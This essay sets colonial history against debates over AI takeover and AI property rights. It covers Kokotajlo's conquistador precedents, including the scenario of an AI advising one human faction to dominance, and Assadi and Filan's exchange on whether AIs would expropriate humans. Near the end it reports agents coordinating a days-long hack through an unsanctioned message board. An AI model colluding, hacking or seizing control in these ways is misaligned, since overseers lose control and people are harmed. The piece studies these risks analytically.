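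Salib and Goldstein argue that a right to trade avoids this trap because trade makes both sides richer, whereas other rights only divide what already exists. More wealth gives each side more to lose, but it doesn't make promises about how to divide that wealth later any easier to believe. In Fearon's model, war happens because the sides can't believe such promises. Goldstein also recommends trade, but alongside better measurement of what AI systems can do and limits on how fast they improve.

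He also doubts that humans and AI could keep a war limited. States often stop at borders, coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians. These limits are obvious to both sides, and each side has something similar to lose by crossing them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious limits focal points. An AI might have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres might stand inside human cities. Humans could then offer the AI little in return for sparing human civilians.

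Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry between humans and AI systems. AI systems could have their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides had a border to respect. Humans could also publish a "price list", an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. For each human city, the list would name a cluster of computers that humans would destroy if AI systems destroyed that city.

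A clear boundary might help, but someone would have to enforce it. The Royal Proclamation of 1763 drew one along the Appalachians, among the most obvious natural boundaries in eastern North America, but settlers crossed it.

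## The dispute over colonial precedents for AI, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, writers on AI have argued over many colonial examples, including the settlers who crossed the Appalachians. The debate was first about whether a small party with a modest advantage could take over from a much larger one, and later moved to motive and how often a power that could take everything has done so.

### Small forces and divided empires

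In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He gave three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer an empire of several million. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost the capital in 1520, and returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 Native allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 soldiers, just after a civil war, and then ruled through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

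Kokotajlo thinks all three had better technology and more experience of dealing with strangers, but no overwhelming advantage. They knew little about the places they attacked, and they also fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as largely diplomacy, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, asked whether steel armour had made the Spaniards almost invulnerable. Kokotajlo answered that many of them had swapped it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. An AI might similarly need no miraculous weapons, since it could advise one human faction to victory over the others and end up giving the orders.

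Kokotajlo cautioned that he was not a historian, that he had read only Wikipedia, and that three cases proved nothing about AI. In the comments on his post, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, objected that disease largely explained the conquests in the Americas. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which started the civil war. Barnett thought the real lesson for AI might be about engineered pandemics. Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had no help from disease, and that even if disease had cut the Native Americans' strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have beaten opponents a thousand times stronger on paper. He conceded that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories.

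He was probably right to withdraw it for Mexico, but not for Peru. Cortés made his most important alliance, with the city-state of Tlaxcala, a year before smallpox reached the Aztec capital. The epidemic did then weaken the city he besieged. In Peru, Pizarro exploited a division that an epidemic had probably caused.

Albuquerque is a weaker example than he first appears. Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque had completed a plan to control Indian Ocean trade by 1513, but in that year he failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, and spices continued to reach Egypt by that route. In the Banda Islands the Portuguese bought nutmeg as other merchants did. Many small forces also failed elsewhere. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four reached Mexico, and the English East India Company lost badly when it attacked the Mughals. These failures do not refute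 Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that a small force can occasionally succeed.

His cases are weak evidence about motive, because Cortés and Pizarro came to conquer and had no long-standing trade to lose. Bengal is a closer precedent for an AI that already works throughout the economy. The East India Company had traded there for generations and had the local bankers' trust when it found a court faction willing to help it replace the nawab.

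### Ants and small countries

People who suggest that a powerful AI would trade with humans often hear the reply that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who studies AI risk, thinks this reply underestimates what ants could offer. They could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. She estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. Nobody can force ants to do this work, and nobody buys it because people can't explain the offer to them. AI systems can talk to humans, so they would not have this problem.

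Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us, but she doubts that this must happen as soon as AI becomes powerful. She argues that some deals would remain even after it happened. If people could tell ants to leave the house or die, both sides would gain from the ants' leaving. She is right, but the United States offered the Cherokees roughly the same bargain.

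The colonial cases suggest that communication makes trade possible but doesn't make it safe. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved. The Bandanese negotiated with the Dutch for years before the Dutch conquered them, and the Cherokees argued their case in English before the Supreme Court but were still forced off their land.

Barnett has argued that relations between stronger and weaker groups of humans are often peaceful, and that they are a better guide to AI than relations between humans and animals. Large countries mostly trade with small ones instead of invading them, and large companies hire low-paid workers instead of enslaving them. He credits institutions and incentives more than kindness. His examples are real but fairly modern. Large states often annexed weaker ones in the nineteenth century, and employers in many places bought workers when the law allowed it. If institutions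 keep the peace, much depends on who would enforce them against an AI.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi has made the most developed case that AIs would enforce property rights in their own interest. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories. *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last revised in January 2026, proposes letting AIs with stable goals earn wages and own property. Filan interviewed him about it the next month in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk.

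Models such as Thompson's hold only if humans have something to sell or be taxed on. In Assadi's proposal, humans could live off land and shares without doing any useful work. The AIs would leave them alone because taking everything from one group would make every other owner wonder whether they were next. Owners who expect to be robbed stop working and investing, so even a successful thief would find less to buy.

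Alaska is Assadi's main example. The state has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and could easily win the war that followed. He thinks they refrain mostly because seizing that wealth would destroy trust in everyone's property rights.

He expects many kinds of AI with different abilities. If humans lost everything once they stopped being useful, the weakest kind would expect the same to happen to it when newer models made it useless, so it would want the law to protect owners who were no longer useful. The strongest kind might have nothing to fear, but it would still need the other AIs' work. If it robbed the humans, the other AIs might strike or demand higher wages, and they could wreck their own data centres before it took them. AIs would also have joined the human economy while they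 were still worse than people at many tasks, so they would already hold property under human law. Replacing that law with one that protected only AIs would be risky for all of them.

Assadi says the argument would fail for a single AI that could quickly outgrow the rest of the economy, or for a group of AIs that could coordinate perfectly, because neither would have anyone to reassure. It could also fail because some AIs might hate humans. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't.

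### Whether idle owners are safe

Filan doubts that robbing people who produce nothing would frighten those who produce something. AIs could protect the property of everyone who does useful work and no one else's. An American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but an AI might not imagine being in a retired human's.

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* borrows a comparison between humans living off the work of AIs and the landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Governments have sometimes expropriated such landowners without frightening everyone else. In the late 1940s, under American occupation, Japan forced landlords to sell most of their rented farmland for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. Nearly everyone else's property stayed secure, and the economy grew quickly over the next two decades.

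Assadi's own example of ruin, Russia after 1917, also fits Filan's objection fairly well. Industrial output fell by about 80% under the Bolsheviks, partly because of civil war. Peasants had seized the landlords' estates and kept farming them, but they planted less when the government began to requisition their grain. Taking from producers did much more harm to output than taking from people who lived off rent.

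Assadi answers that any AI might become an idle owner itself, and might even want to retire, although Filan points out that a company would be unlikely to build an AI with that wish. The Japanese tenants who got the land also expected to grow old, but they took it anyway. They could tell themselves that the law had been aimed at landlords.

Filan also asks why people eat pigs if fear of setting a bad example is so powerful. Humans may soon face AIs as far above them as they are above pigs, yet hardly anyone has changed their diet for this reason. Assadi replies that most people have never considered the possibility, whereas AIs will always know that better models are coming. He adds that pigs don't follow any rule against killing. Both replies have some force, but he still has no historical case in which fear of a stronger successor restrained anyone.

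### Secure property for insiders only

Slave societies are a harder problem for Assadi's argument. In the American South, courts protected land titles and enforced contracts between white people for generations while the law treated Black people as property. White owners had little reason to fear being enslaved themselves, because race and descent marked who could be. Free Black people had good reason to fear it, since kidnappers sold some of them into slavery, but they lacked the power to threaten the system.

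A later American case is closer to the Alaska example. In 1942 the government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them citizens, and many lost their farms and businesses or had to sell them for a fraction of their value. Other Americans kept investing. This was more a coerced sale than a total seizure, but it shows that a government can take a great deal from an easily identified minority without making the majority feel unsafe.

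Assadi's partial answer is that the line between AIs and humans is only one of many along which the world could split, and that most such divisions never lead to war. If war did come, each side might include both humans and AIs. He thinks AIs are most likely to unite against humans if humans deny rights to all of them. He cites Haiti, whose first ruler had most of the remaining French killed in 1804, after a revolution by enslaved people. By then Napoleon had also sent an army to invade and had restored slavery in another French colony, so the Haitians had reason to doubt any French promise.

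If AIs have rights, the line between them and humans may well matter less. But it would still have the two features that let white Southerners feel secure: it would be easy to see, and no AI could end up on the human side by accident.

### Small seizures and first breaches

Assadi argues mainly against total expropriation, and Filan points out that partial expropriation is common and sometimes profitable. Assadi agrees, and considers Jefferson's policy towards the Native nations economically rational, although it relied on partly coerced sales. By his description, the policy would have left those nations with perhaps a tenth of their land. People who owned a tenth of a far larger AI economy could still be richer than they are now, but only if their holdings grew with the economy, unlike the fixed land of a reservation.

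Filan also worries that one breach would lead to others. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to seize human property, and each decides independently. With 20 AIs, the chance that at least one tries is about 10%. With 200, it is about 63%. Once one has succeeded, the rest have less reason to hold back, since trust in the system is already damaged. Assadi's argument requires many AIs so that each has others to fear, but having more AIs also makes it more likely that at least one will attempt a seizure.

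Assadi hopes AIs would police one another to protect the system, just as he thinks the United States should have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land. Filan replies that it would have been hard for the United States to police its own president. Rival powers in West Africa in the 1880s did not restrain each other either; when France advanced, Britain claimed more land for itself.

### How rare total expropriation has been

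Assadi is right that conquerors have seldom taken everything. He tells Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, which is true of some of its members. Cortés's men tortured the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, to make him reveal where gold was hidden, and Cortés hanged him in 1525. But in 1526 Cortés granted the tribute and labour of the town of Tacuba to Isabel Moctezuma, whose father, the emperor Moctezuma, he had taken hostage. She married Spaniards, and the crown later gave descendants of her half-brother Pedro the title of count. Tlaxcala kept its own government and much of its land as a reward for its alliance with the Spanish, though it still paid tribute.

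Spain spared these nobles because, as Assadi himself says, they made the colony easier to run. They knew who owed what and could make people pay. Ordinary families supplied the tribute and the forced labour, while epidemics killed most of the population of central Mexico within a century. As Spanish officials took over collecting tribute, many local lords lost their wealth and authority.

Assadi also uses the Mongols as an example. Around 1230, some at the Mongol court wanted to clear northern China of its farmers and turn the land into pasture. The farmers survived because Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser, persuaded the ruler Ögedei that taxing them would bring in more. The story comes from Chinese biographies of Yelü Chucai, though Assadi attributes it to *The Secret History of the Mongols*.

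Most of the survivors Assadi cites therefore survived because their conquerors wanted revenue. The British kept Indian princes on their thrones because the princes governed cheaply. The conquered kept working, or helped govern those who worked, and the conquerors lived off the proceeds. Assadi wants to protect humans who do neither, so the rarity of total expropriation is weaker evidence that these humans would be safe than he suggests.

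He treats Cherokee removal as an irrational exception, the product of racism and weak policing, and says that other nations learned from it not to deal with the United States. But removal suited Georgia's voters, and other nations kept signing treaties.

### Tasmania

Assadi finds Tasmania the hardest case, since he thinks total expropriation was clearly rational there. He believes AI would be different because the gap in ability in Tasmania was enormous and the colonists and the Tasmanians had never shared a system of property. His account has several errors, some of which affect the comparison.

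Aboriginal people had lived in Tasmania for nearly 30,000 years when rising seas cut it off from the mainland about 12,000 years ago. They used fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. Assadi's essay likens them to "a human group from half a million years ago", which is badly wrong. They were modern humans who managed grassland with fire, and soon after the British arrived they were breeding European dogs and hunting with them.

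A French expedition landed in 1772 and killed at least one man. Around 1800, seal hunters began working in the strait to the north. They traded dogs, flour and tobacco with the coastal peoples for skins and the labour of women, who were expert sealers. They also kidnapped many women. The British founded a colony in 1803. The next year soldiers fired on a large Aboriginal party at Risdon Cove, near what is now Hobart. Witnesses disagreed about whether a few people or dozens had died.

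For about twenty years the colony was small, and the two peoples lived beside each other with some trade and intermittent killing. Then wool became profitable, and in the 1820s colonists took over the open grasslands for sheep. By 1830 the colony had about 24,000 colonists, while historians usually put the Aboriginal population before contact at a few thousand. As in Virginia, the colonists wanted the land and had little need for the people on it.

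The Black War followed, lasting from the mid-1820s to early 1832. Aboriginal fighters raided farms and huts by day, and colonists often attacked camps at night. The fighting killed more than 200 colonists and probably 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828 and later offered a bounty for captives. In October 1830 he sent about 2,200 men across the island in a long line to drive the remaining fighters onto a peninsula. In seven weeks, at a cost of about £30,000, the men captured two people and killed two others. The war was long and expensive for the colonists despite their large advantage in weapons.

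Negotiation ended the war, although Assadi says it was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. George Augustus Robinson, a builder whom Arthur employed as a go-between, travelled the island with Aboriginal guides, including a woman named Truganini. Two nations had fought hardest, and on the last day of 1831 he persuaded their surviving fighters, whose party was down to 26 people, to give up. He then removed the people of the west, some by force, although few colonists wanted their land.

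The government sent about 200 people to Flinders Island, in the strait. (The interview transcript has "Baffin Island", which is in the Canadian Arctic.) They lived in poor housing at a settlement called Wybalenna, and most of them died, chiefly of influenza, pneumonia and tuberculosis. In 1846 some of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur and had kept their side of it. This was a commitment problem, because once they had stopped fighting they could not make the government keep its side. In 1847 the government moved the remaining 47 to Oyster Cove, near Hobart.

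Tasmania has a large living Aboriginal community, although the colony declared the Aboriginal Tasmanians extinct when Truganini died in 1876. Assadi comes close to repeating that claim when he calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct", though he mentions one small population descended from sealers and Aboriginal women. Many of the community's families descend from the women of the sealing islands, and others from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at Wybalenna, had eleven children and recorded songs in her own language before she died in 1905. In the 2021 census about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Not all of them have Tasmanian ancestors, and the community has argued over who belongs to it, mostly on the basis of family records rather than the genetic evidence that Assadi mentions. The state has returned several places to the community since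 1995, including Risdon Cove and Wybalenna, and its members teach a language reconstructed from old word lists and recordings.

The colonists also claimed to share a legal system with the Tasmanians. British officials regarded Aboriginal people as subjects whom the law protected, and Arthur had picture boards put up showing a colonist being hanged for killing an Aboriginal man. His courts hanged Aboriginal men for killing colonists but hardly ever punished colonists for killing Aboriginal people.

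### Where AI differs from the colonisers

AIs would at least start out inside human law, whereas most colonisers brought a foreign legal system with them. Salib and Goldstein want to take advantage of this by granting AIs legal rights while humans still run the courts. An AI with savings in a human bank would have more to lose from a collapse of human law than a Georgia settler did from breaking Cherokee law. But the Cherokees and the Japanese Americans were subject to the same courts as the people who took their property, so shared law helps only if somebody strong enough wants to enforce it.

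Humans also have a great advantage that no colonised people had, because they build the AIs. The Bandanese could not choose Coen's character, inspect his thoughts or test how he would behave with a fleet. AI companies can attempt all of this, though their methods are unreliable. Assadi's proposal partly depends on their ability to shape an AI's character, since they would have to train AIs that willingly paid back the cost of making them. Filan objects that anyone who can train an AI to hand over its wages can probably train it to do whatever else they want, and would not need property rights for protection. Assadi replies that the values of later AIs may drift, and that property rights would matter most after that happened.

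An AI does not eat, so it has no need for farmland, the main thing settlers in Georgia and Tasmania wanted. It might be content with deserts, or eventually with places off the Earth. In the meantime it would need electricity, metals and sites for machines, which people also use. Not having a biological body also removes some protections that weaker peoples once had. Fur traders on Hudson Bay bought food from Native hunters, and fever kept European armies out of West Africa. An AI would not depend on people for food or catch diseases.

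Copying makes the comparison worse for humans. Britain never had enough people in India to replace the Indian soldiers, clerks and weavers it relied on, and the Dutch had to keep shipping enslaved people to Banda to work the nutmeg groves. An AI that learned a job could fill every such post with copies of itself as fast as it could get computers to run them. Filan points out that this makes conquest more tempting, because an AI that seized a weaker AI's hardware could run more copies of itself on it, whereas Americans who seized Alaska could not use it to make more Americans in the same way. Copies may also coordinate more easily than colonists did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the evaluator METR in August, found that OpenAI agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days through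 an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's summary.

The speed of change may matter most, because the weaker side needs time to adapt. Japan needed about forty years after Perry's arrival to win its first agreement to end foreign courts on its soil, and the Native nations around the Great Lakes had generations to learn how to play France off against Britain. Assadi expects AI to enter the economy gradually, which would give humans some of that time. He puts the chance that AI will go through a period of explosive improvement to its own software at only 5 to 10%, partly because AIs would be limited to the chips they already had. That estimate looks low given how quickly Claude has taken over research work at Anthropic.
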